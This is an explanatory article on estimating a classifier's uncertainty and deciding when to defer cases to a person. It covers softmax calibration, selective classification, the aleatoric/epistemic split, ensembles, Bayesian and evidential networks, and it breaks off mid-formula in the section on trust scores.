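# Uncertainty in classifiers: estimating when a prediction is wrong and when a person should decide

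## What are confidence, uncertainty and deferral in a classifier?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. A spam filter sorts email into two classes, a postcode reader sorts images of handwritten digits into ten, and a medical classifier might sort scans into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers using examples that people have already labelled.

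An ordinary classifier always returns one of its classes, even if it was built to read scans and is given a blurred image or an unrelated photograph. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, describes always giving an answer as both the key function of such models and a drawback, since some inputs are much harder than others. The usual remedy starts with having the classifier output a number along with its answer. A confidence score is any such number for which higher values should mean that the answer is more likely to be correct. An uncertainty estimate instead rises with the chance of a mistake. Deferral means passing a case to a person to decide.

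Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 hospital scans and gets 900 right. It is accurate enough to be useful but makes too many mistakes to be left unsupervised, and its accuracy figure doesn't show which 100 answers are wrong. If a radiologist has time to re-read 200 scans and picks them at random, they will contain about 20 of the mistakes, and about 10% of the other 800 answers will still be wrong. Now suppose that 70 of the mistakes are among the 200 scans with the lowest confidence scores. Re-reading those scans instead leaves 30 mistakes in 800, which is under 4%. The practical question is whether anything distinguishes the errors from the correct answers before anyone knows the right answers.

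### From raw scores to percentages

The obvious candidate is the percentage that most classifiers already produce. A neural network does not compute it directly. The last layer of the network gives one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the share of class $k$ is

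$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a scan classifier has three classes (normal, benign growth, malignant growth) and gives one scan the logits 2, 1 and 0.1. Raising $e$ to each of these gives roughly 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which total 11.21. Dividing each by the total gives 66%, 24% and 10%. The classifier answers "normal", the class with the largest share, and its confidence score is 66%. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) calls this score the softmax response and describes it as widely used. Subtracting the score from 100% gives a simple uncertainty estimate of 34%.

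Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that the 66% is the probability that the scan really is normal. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a textbook draft, defines a classifier's output probabilities as the likelihood that the prediction is correct. Many researchers object to this reading, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) includes a page of their objections, among them Tucker Kirven's from 2020: "Just adding a softmax activation does not magically turn outputs into probabilities." The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the textbook definition describes what the number is meant to be.

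Doubling the three logits, to 4, 2 and 0.2, shows why they are right. Softmax now gives 86%, 12% and 2%, and the largest class is still the largest. A classifier that doubled its logits on every scan would therefore give the same 1,000 answers and make the same 100 mistakes, but with higher confidence. The two sets of percentages cannot both be the true probabilities, even though the values in each set are positive and add up to 100%.

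### Why training does not fix this

The usual training penalty depends on the percentages that the network gives. For each example, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the share given to the correct class. If "normal" is correct, the penalty is 0.42 for a share of 66% and 0.15 for a share of 86%. In theory this is a good penalty, because only the true probabilities minimise its expected value over all possible data, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

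But a real network trains on a limited set of examples, and a big enough network can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly. Guo and colleagues explain that the penalty can then still fall if the network becomes more confident. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error rate on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its answers improved. Guo and colleagues found that overconfidence grew with the size of the network, but they did not claim to have proved what caused it.

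The overconfidence reported in 2017 is not universal. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and found them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was right less often (81.8%), but its confidence was off by only about four points. This pattern did not fully carry over to four sets of medical images, where the results depended on the type of network and its generation made little difference. Finding out whether a particular scan classifier is overconfident or underconfident therefore requires testing it on the relevant kind of scan.

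Softmax also has to divide the full 100% among the known classes even when the input belongs to none of them, and better training on the same classes would not fix this. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a postcode reader faced with a bug splattered across the page. The right response is "none of the above", but softmax divides the 100% among the ten digits. In the three-class scan example, if every logit is lowered by seven, to −5, −6 and −6.9, the output is still 66%, 24% and 10%, because softmax keeps only the differences between the scores. The percentages therefore don't show whether every class scored low. Developers could add a "none of the above" class, but Rudner and Toner note that they rarely have data covering everything that might belong in it.

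### Training, calibration and test data

Because the percentages may be unreliable, developers have to compare them with outcomes, and the choice of data matters a great deal. They usually divide the labelled examples into separate sets. They fit the network on the training set. They then use a calibration set (many papers call it a validation set), which the network has not trained on, to adjust its confidence scores or to choose a cut-off below which it should not answer. They leave the test set untouched until the end, when they use it to measure performance. In the running example, the 1,000 scans are a test set.

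The data are kept separate because a model usually does better on examples it has learned from than on new ones. In a 1968 study that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Peter Lachenbruch and Ray Mickey found it "quite misleading" to estimate a classifier's error rate on the same sample used to build it, because the estimate was far too low unless the sample was large. Confidence scores have the same weakness, which is why most of the methods Ruggieri and Pugnana survey use a held-out set.

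Even a clean split depends on the calibration and test data resembling the data the classifier will meet in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car that learned to drive in San Francisco and then has to cope with a Boston winter. For a scan reader, the shift might be a second hospital with a different make of scanner. The figure of 900 right out of 1,000 describes the scans it was measured on, and is a reasonable guess for others like them. Engineers can prepare for changes they foresee, such as snow in Boston, but after an unforeseen change there is no guarantee that a classifier's percentages will stay as accurate as they were in the laboratory.

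### Showing, withholding and passing on

If a classifier has a useful confidence score, people still have to decide how to use it. Ruggieri and Pugnana organise their survey around this choice. The main options are worth distinguishing because they require different things from the score.

One option is to show the number to the user. The classifier still answers every case, and a person uses the number to decide how to act on the answer. Rudner and Toner give the example of a doctor looking at two eye scans, one with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with 30%. A classifier would label neither as diseased, but the doctor would probably order further tests only for the second patient. For this use, the number must be about right, since the doctor will act on its size.

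Another option is selective classification, which withholds the answer when the score falls below a threshold. This works if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, even if the percentages are inaccurate. Withholding need not involve a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a self-driving car that slows down or stops in dense fog because the camera image is too poor to act on. Hendrickx and colleagues separate two grounds for withholding. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies in a region where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, perhaps because healthy and diseased scans overlap there. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training examples. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that applies novelty rejection by giving no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. The softmax percentage is better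 suited to detecting ambiguity than novelty, because it can be high even for an input unlike the training examples, such as a bug on an envelope.

The remaining option is deferral, where a person takes over the case. In Rabanser's examples, a radiologist takes over when the model cannot confidently call a tumour benign or malignant, and a human analyst takes over borderline loan applications. Unlike with withholding alone, the benefit of deferral also depends on how good the person is. A radiologist who misreads the difficult scans as often as the classifier does will add cost and delay without reducing errors. But the radiologist may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the results of other tests. In learned deferral, developers train the system on data about its own answers and the person's, so that it can estimate which is more likely to be right on a given case.

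### Trust and reliance

Any use that involves people also depends on how they respond, and researchers distinguish what people feel about a system from what they do with it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *The More You Know* (2019), a study of drivers in a simulator, uses the same definition. Reliance is a behaviour, which Lee and See describe as engaging the automation or switching it off, although they acknowledge that it is often a matter of degree.

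Trust influences reliance, particularly when a system is too complicated for its users to understand fully, but the two don't always match. A nurse may distrust a triage program and follow it anyway because the ward is short of staff. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), based on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, found that they trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, apparently because asking a machine was socially easier. Interviews like these can show that this mismatch exists, but not how common it is.

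In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, which means accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Counting how often people agree with the system is not enough either. A radiologist who accepted all 1,000 of the scan classifier's answers would be right 900 times, but would also have accepted all 100 errors and contributed nothing to the result.

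### From cheque readers to neural networks

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Deteriorated print and noise from the reading devices made some characters ambiguous, so Chow's 1957 paper added a "reject" output to the characters the machine could recognise. The designer assigns a penalty to each kind of outcome, with a larger penalty for a misreading than for a rejection, and the machine makes whichever decision has the lowest expected penalty.

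Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with an analysis of how many rejections it takes to remove a given number of errors. The rejected characters went for "rescan or manual inspection", which amounts to deferral. Chow acknowledged that the machine would have read some of them correctly. His rule for choosing what to reject is the best possible if the designer knows the true probability of each class for each input, but in practice the designer usually doesn't. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are very inaccurate.

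Over the following decades, researchers added reject options to one type of classifier after another and adapted Chow's approach to probabilities estimated from data. Neural networks were far more accurate than earlier classifiers, but their probabilities were often worse, as Guo and colleagues showed in 2017, so the old difficulty returned on a larger scale. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had meanwhile proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline for spotting a network's mistakes. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) describes their result as a usable but imperfect signal, which is fair because the probabilities can all be too high and still tend to be lower on wrong answers. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed how to set a threshold on such a score so that a network's error rate on the cases it answers stays below a chosen limit.

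These methods did not consider how accurate the person receiving the rejected cases would be. Chow's calculation assigned a penalty to each rejection but ignored whether the clerk who inspected the cheque would read it correctly. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer, in which the person's record of right and wrong decisions helps determine which cases they receive.

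## What does it mean for a classifier to be probably wrong?

Suppose a classifier $h$ reads a scan $x$ and answers "normal". The error probability of that answer is the chance that the correct class is something else, given the scan:

$$e(x) = P(Y \neq h(x) \mid X = x)$$

Here $X$ stands for the input, $Y$ for its correct class and $h(x)$ for the class the classifier predicts. If 100 patients produced this same scan and 20 of them turned out to have a growth, the answer "normal" would have an error probability of 20%. Real patients don't produce identical scans, so nobody can find this probability by counting, and philosophers dispute whether a single case has one true probability. But the definition makes clear that the error probability means how often the answer is wrong in the world.

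The classifier's own percentages imply another estimate of the probability that it is wrong. If it always names the class with the largest share, this estimate is $1 - \max_k p_k$. For the scan with shares of 66% normal, 24% benign and 10% malignant, the estimate is 34%. Doubling the logits would cut it to 14% but leave the error probability $e(x)$ unchanged.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives an example of how far a model's implied chance of error can be from its actual error rate. In medical terms, suppose that 70% of patients with a certain scan have a disease. Model A puts the chance of disease at 70% and Model B puts it at 30%, so each implies a 30% chance that its answer is wrong. Model A answers "diseased" and is wrong 30% of the time, but Model B answers "healthy" and is wrong 70% of the time. Model B's output alone doesn't show this, so finding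 it requires a comparison with real diagnoses.

### Uncertainty as an expected loss

Subtracting the largest share from 100% might look like an arbitrary way to boil down a list of percentages. Decision theory gives a reason for it. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from the decision that someone has to make and from a loss function, which sets a cost $\ell(a, k)$ for taking action $a$ when the correct class is $k$. Under a given set of beliefs, every action has an expected loss. The sensible choice is the action with the lowest one, and that lowest expected loss is the uncertainty:

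$$U(p) = \min_a \sum_k p_k \, \ell(a, k)$$

The measure of uncertainty depends on the decision, an idea that has been traced to Morris DeGroot's 1962 work, among others.

The simplest decision is to name one class, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is called 0-1 loss. On the example scan, the expected loss is 0.34 for "normal", 0.76 for "benign" and 0.90 for "malignant", so "normal" is the best choice. In general, naming class $k$ has an expected loss of $1 - p_k$, so the best choice is the class with the highest probability. The uncertainty is then $1 - \max_k p_k$, the probability of error implied by the model's class probabilities.

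Now suppose that the action is to report a whole list of probabilities, and the cost is the negative-logarithm penalty used in training, known as log loss. The best report is the list one actually believes. Someone who thinks two classes equally likely expects to pay 0.69 for reporting 50% and 50%, but 1.20 for reporting 90% and 10%. The lowest expected loss is a quantity called entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

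Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one class has 100% of the probability, 0.69 nats for a fair coin and 1.79 nats for a fair die. The example scan has an entropy of 0.85 nats.

Squared error leads to a third measure, the variance. Suppose the outcome is 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy, and the model gives disease a 30% chance. The action is to report a number, and the loss is the square of its distance from the outcome. The expected loss is lowest when the number is the average outcome, 0.3. It is then $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$, which is the variance of the outcome.

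Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that the decision and the loss determine which measure of uncertainty to use, so nobody has to choose one by taste. Two people with the same beliefs can properly use different measures for different decisions. But the derivation uses only the model's beliefs, and the "best" action is best only according to those beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, as Model B's are, the expected loss is wrong too, so they insist that uncertainty alone is "not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model".

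The chance of error implied by a model's probabilities can differ from its actual error rate. For Model B, the implied chance is 0.30 but the actual rate is 0.70. Even a model that used the true probabilities would be wrong 30% of the time, since 30% of these patients are healthy. The remaining 0.40 comes from acting on Model B's probabilities instead of the true ones. This extra error can be any size even when the uncertainty score is low.

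### When some mistakes cost more

A hospital that counts every mistake equally treats a missed cancer like a false alarm. The remedy is to average the actual costs. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, define the conditional risk of a classifier on an input as its expected loss given that input:

$$g(x) = \sum_k \ell(h(x), k) \, P(Y = k \mid X = x)$$

With 0-1 loss, the conditional risk is exactly the error probability $e(x)$. With other losses, it can rank cases differently. Suppose that missing a malignant growth has a loss of 20, any other mistake has a loss of 1, and the percentages are accurate. Calling the example scan "normal" then has a conditional risk of $0.24 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 20 = 2.24$. On a second scan, with shares of 55% normal, 44% benign and 1% malignant, the answer "normal" is more likely to be wrong (45% against 34%), but its conditional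 risk is only 0.64. A radiologist who has time for only one of the two should review the example scan.

The same costs also change which answer is best. On the example scan, "malignant" is 90% likely to be wrong, but its expected cost is 0.90, compared with 2.24 for "normal". An answer that is probably wrong can therefore still be the right one to give, at least if a false alarm leads only to another test. A classifier that always names the most likely class ignores these costs. Conditional risk applies to whatever answer the classifier gives, whereas the decision-theoretic measure assumes the best available action.

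Conditional risk also differs because it averages the loss over the true probabilities instead of the probabilities the model assigns. Vasilyev and colleagues point out that nobody can observe it directly, because each scan usually comes with one diagnosis and so reveals only one loss. Developers have to estimate it and can then defer a case to an expert when the estimate passes a threshold.

### When the measures disagree

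With two classes, error probability, entropy and variance all rise as the predicted probabilities approach 50-50. Their values differ, but they rank cases in the same order, so a developer who wants to send the most uncertain tenth of cases to a doctor would pick the same ones with any of them.

With three or more classes, this is no longer true. Suppose a classifier chooses among six diagnoses. For patient A, it gives 60% to one, 40% to another and nothing to the other four. For patient B, it gives 65% to one and 7% to each of the other five.

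| | Error probability implied | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Patient B | 0.35 | 1.21 |

The classifier is more likely to be wrong about patient A, even though its prediction for patient B has nearly twice the entropy. Entropy depends on how the probability is spread over all the classes, while error probability depends only on how much lies outside the top class. If the percentages are accurate, 1,000 patients like A would include 400 errors and 1,000 like B would include 350. If a hospital could review only one group and chose the one with higher entropy, it would review the group with fewer errors. Entropy might still help a doctor plan further tests, because there is one alternative to rule out for patient A and five for patient B.

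In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) concluded that for selective classification, the measure of uncertainty should ideally come from the same loss used to judge the results. A related paper by the same researchers, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), points out that performance on this task depends only on how a measure ranks the cases. If the aim is few wrong answers among those the classifier keeps, this favours error probability as the measure.

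In practice the choice may matter less than this example suggests. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues tried several certainty measures, including the largest probability and entropy, with seven types of model that read ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. No way of estimating certainty was clearly best. This is partly to be expected, because for a yes-or-no question such as whether a tumour is cancerous, the largest probability and entropy always rank cases in the same order.

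### Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

So far, we have treated uncertainty as a summary of one list of percentages. Many researchers also want to know where the uncertainty comes from. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases in which a patient consults several doctors. In the first, all the doctors say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis. In the second, each doctor is confident, but they contradict one another. The patient is equally unsure in both cases, but for different reasons.

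Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which they attribute to randomness or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which they attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. In the standard textbook account, more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the terms described uncertainty in modelling before they reached machine learning in the 2010s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to make the distinction precise.

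To put numbers on the two, developers usually need several models that could all plausibly fit the training data. Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ be the predictions of $M$ such models for one input, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. The standard formula, which *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) sets out for a finite set of models, is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{"aleatoric"}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{"epistemic"}}$$

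The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic term is the rest of the total uncertainty, and it is zero if the models all agree. It is called mutual information because it measures how much we would expect to learn about which model is right by observing the outcome.

Here are three pairs of models, each giving probabilities for two classes:

| Predictions of the two models | Error probability of the average | Total | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
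|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |

The pairs in the top two rows have the same average, and so the same error probability and total entropy. If that average is accurate, an answer based on it is wrong half the time in both cases. The split doesn't change how likely the answer is to be wrong, but it might affect what to do about it.

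The same subtraction works with error probability in place of entropy. For the contradictory pair, the average prediction has an implied error of 0.5 and each model alone has 0.1, which leaves an epistemic term of 0.4. The term is zero for the pair in the bottom row, because both models favour the same class and differ only in how strongly. The best epistemic measure depends on the task. Hofman and colleagues found that a measure based on 0-1 loss did best at choosing new training examples, while mutual information did best at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

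### The case against the split

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many different things. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data, for the randomness in the training labels, for the randomness in the test labels, and for the average entropy in the formula. These can all be different. The average entropy describes the current models, and if they have seen only a few scans, it can be a poor estimate of the entropy that will remain after a million. For example, two models trained on the same few scans might both give "normal" a probability of 99%. The formula would then give almost no uncertainty of either kind, even though the models had seen very little data.

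They tested this on problems simple enough to solve exactly, using between 1 and 1,000 training examples. With little data, the epistemic term was often far from the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the entropy. They also cite earlier experiments in which assuming that all of the uncertainty would vanish would have been more accurate than using the epistemic term. The formula is arithmetically correct, but they object to reading one of its terms as a forecast of what more data will do.

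Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and give a case on which they disagree. Suppose a model has ruled out every chance of disease except exactly 0% and exactly 100%, but cannot distinguish between those two. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the plausible answers, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of plausible answers left, it is close to zero, because only two remain. Another school measures distance from the training data, so its answer would depend on how many similar scans the model was trained on. Alamri and colleagues calculate that mutual information is 0.69 nats in this case, but only 0.19 if every chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Some researchers regard that second state as complete ignorance and want it to score highest.

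The term "aleatoric" has a similar problem. A model that is too simple for its task will stay uncertain however much data it receives. This happens, for example, when a model can only separate healthy from diseased patients with a straight line but the true boundary is curved. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others don't because a better model can. Alamri and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial problem where they knew the true probabilities. Even with 20,000 training examples, very small networks were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, and larger networks removed the excess. They also found that more data can increase uncertainty. A large enough network was overconfident when trained on few examples, and with more examples it became less certain and its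 probabilities became more accurate.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the mutual-information term and the part that disappears with more of the same training data. The proof relies on an example like this one. A hospital has a huge archive of scans from its old machine and has just bought a new one. On the new machine's images, a certain shadow either always means disease or never does. Both are equally likely, and the old scans contain no clue. For a new scan with the shadow, the mutual-information formula counts all 0.69 nats of uncertainty as epistemic. Another million scans from the old machine would not reduce it, but one diagnosed case with the shadow from the new machine would remove it entirely. Young also shows that in a milder version, where a small fraction of the archive comes from the new machine,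 more data does eventually help, but the amount required grows in inverse proportion to that fraction.

Evidence also suggests that estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are often strongly correlated in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared many ways of estimating the two and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. At the top of that range, both estimates put inputs in almost the same order, so the second adds almost no information. But this may be a fault of the estimators. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a system that estimates the two separately. Its epistemic score tracked the model's errors, and its aleatoric score tracked disagreement among human annotators. The aleatoric score did so only where the data included labels that recorded such disagreement,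 which many datasets lack.

### What the split is good for

The best argument for keeping the distinction is that it can help people decide whether to collect more data. Both pairs of models average to 50-50. In the pair where one model gives 90% to "diseased" and the other gives 90% to "healthy", at least one is badly wrong about scans like this, and more labelled examples may show which. In the pair where both give 50%, more examples may only confirm that half of such patients are ill, so the hospital would do better to spend its money on a different test.

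Developers face this choice in active learning, where they pick which examples to pay experts to label. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the distinction is still useful there. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing examples by the epistemic term gave better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though the epistemic term tended to be the worse predictor of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest this is because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next few examples, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time. They do not claim this holds in every setting.

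Other researchers defend the distinction more broadly. In a 2026 paper summarised by Alamri and colleagues, Yusuf Sale and colleagues argue that the critics have found flaws in particular formulas, not in the idea. They say the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, depending on what the developers can change. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, as long as people specify which resource they mean, such as more data, a larger model or more computing time. Another such resource is more information about each case. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month using only its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and more sales records would not change that, but adding the location would explain much of the difference. Similarly, if a scan leaves the diagnosis at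 50-50, a larger archive of scans may not help, but a biopsy may easily resolve it.

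## How is a classifier's uncertainty estimated?

Nobody can observe the error probability of a single answer, so every method uses something observable as a stand-in, such as the percentages the network outputs, the spread of predictions from several networks, or the input's distance from known examples. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, and those that need more are not always better.

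### The classifier's own top percentage

The simplest method measures confidence by the largest softmax share, such as the 66% for "normal" on the example scan. The network has already computed this share, so the method needs no extra data, training or computing time. It can pick out likely mistakes as long as wrong answers tend to get lower shares than right ones. Using the share as an actual probability usually requires a correction fitted on held-out cases, such as temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number.

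*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a paper about image classifiers' confident mistakes, describes the top percentage as still the standard baseline for predicting errors. Its obvious weakness is that it discards a lot of information. ResNet-50, a common image network, summarises each image in 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer reduces them to one logit per class. Several methods use the features directly, for example by measuring how far they are from those of typical training images. Researchers designed these methods to detect unfamiliar inputs, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* reports that they are consistently worse than the top percentage at predicting ordinary errors. It attributes this to most of them measuring how well the features separate the classes, which the last layer has already computed. To predict errors better than the top percentage does, a method needs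 information that the last layer didn't use.

### Training several networks

A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty using several networks trained on the same data. The networks differ because their adjustable numbers, called weights, start at random values and training goes through the examples in random order. Developers often train five or ten networks, run each new scan through all of them and average the percentages. Suppose five networks give "normal" 90%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 40%. The ensemble's confidence is the average, 70%, and the wide spread suggests that the training data are not enough to determine the answer for this scan.

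The method assumes that when the networks are wrong, they will be wrong in different ways. This is plausible for inputs far from the training data, where little constrains the networks, but it isn't guaranteed. If most of the malignant scans in the training set happened to include a ruler, all five networks might learn to rely on the ruler, and they would then make the same confident mistakes.

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as one network, both to train and to run. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026), training on ImageNet took roughly 3 hours for a single network and about 25 for an ensemble. Some variants reduce the computation by sharing parts of the network. A sub-ensemble shares one network and trains only several versions of the last layer, and a BatchEnsemble gives each member its own rescaling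 of a shared set of weights.

Rabanser avoids the extra training runs by saving copies of a single network at intervals during training. If the answer for a scan keeps changing from one copy to the next, the final answer is more suspect. Rabanser reports state-of-the-art results for selective classification with this method. But the copies all come from one run heading towards one solution, whereas separate runs can end at quite different solutions.

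### Sampling the weights

Bayesian neural networks start from a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. Before training, the developer chooses a prior distribution, which describes which weights are plausible. Bayes' rule then combines it with the training data $D$ to give a posterior distribution $p(w \mid D)$. The prediction for an input $x$ is an average over all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

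$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Developers instead draw several weight settings from an approximate posterior, run the network once with each, and average the results as they would for an ensemble.

Approximating the posterior is the difficult part. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe two main approaches in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Variational inference fits a separate bell curve to each weight. This doubles the number of values to learn, since each weight has a mean and a spread, and leaves out any connections between weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through possible combinations of weights, visiting the probable ones more often. It approximates the true posterior more closely but takes a lot of computation and is sensitive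 to its settings. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, who used a very large amount of computation to get a reference posterior with this method and found that faster approximations often differ from it substantially. The choice of prior also affects the result, and Gillis and Trappenberg consider that choice under-examined.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an approximation that takes less computation. The developer trains a network as usual, then keeps training with fairly large steps so that the weights move around near a good solution. The weights are recorded at intervals during this second stage. If one weight takes the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, its average is 1.0 and its standard deviation is about 0.14. SWAG fits a bell curve to the recorded values, including some of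 the correlations between weights, and draws new weight settings from it. Training takes only a little more computation than for one network, but each new scan needs one pass through the network per draw. The method assumes that the region the weights move through during the second stage resembles the posterior, at least around that one solution.

Monte Carlo dropout needs even less preparation. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero on each pass, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running each input many times, and they argued that the results can be treated as samples from an approximate posterior. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues zeroed half the signals and ran every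 image 100 times. A network that already uses dropout needs no further training, but 100 passes take 100 times as much computation as one. The spread of the results also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer often picks for accuracy, and it is hard to see why that rate should also give the right amount of uncertainty.

According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the best uncertainty estimates come from methods that combine several distinct solutions, as deep ensembles do. SWAG and dropout use variations on a single solution, which may all share its mistakes.

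### Networks that output an amount of evidence

Evidential networks are designed to give similar information from one network in one pass. Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced the best-known version in 2018. For each class $k$, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. The values $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$s. The epistemic score, known as vacuity, is the number of classes divided by the same sum.

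| Evidence for normal, benign, malignant | Class probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 17, 0, 0 | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.15 |
| 27, 27, 0 | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.05 |

Vacuity is at its maximum when the network finds no evidence for any class, and every class then gets the same probability. If the network finds plenty of about equally strong evidence for two classes, their probabilities are also nearly equal, but vacuity is low. In principle, a single network can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar scan from an ambiguous one.

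It is difficult to train because a scan's label, such as "normal", shows which class should get the evidence but not whether the total should be 20 or 2,000. The total therefore depends partly on the training penalty, which includes a term that pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. Hofman and colleagues gave this term a final weight of 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 0.01 on ImageNet. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued in 2022 that minimising a loss of this kind does not give a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

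A related design, the posterior network, bases the evidence for each class on a rough count of similar training examples. It compresses each input into a short list of numbers and estimates how dense each class's training examples are near that input in the compressed space. It then multiplies this density by the number of training examples in the class to get the count. An input far from every class should get almost no evidence, if the compression keeps unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones.

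### Distance to the training examples

The trust score uses the training examples directly and works with any classifier. Jiang, Kim and colleagues, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), compute it in two stages. First they remove outliers: within each class, they measure how far each training example is from its tenth-nearest neighbour and drop the most isolated ones. Then, for a new input, they find the distance to the nearest remaining example of each class. The score is

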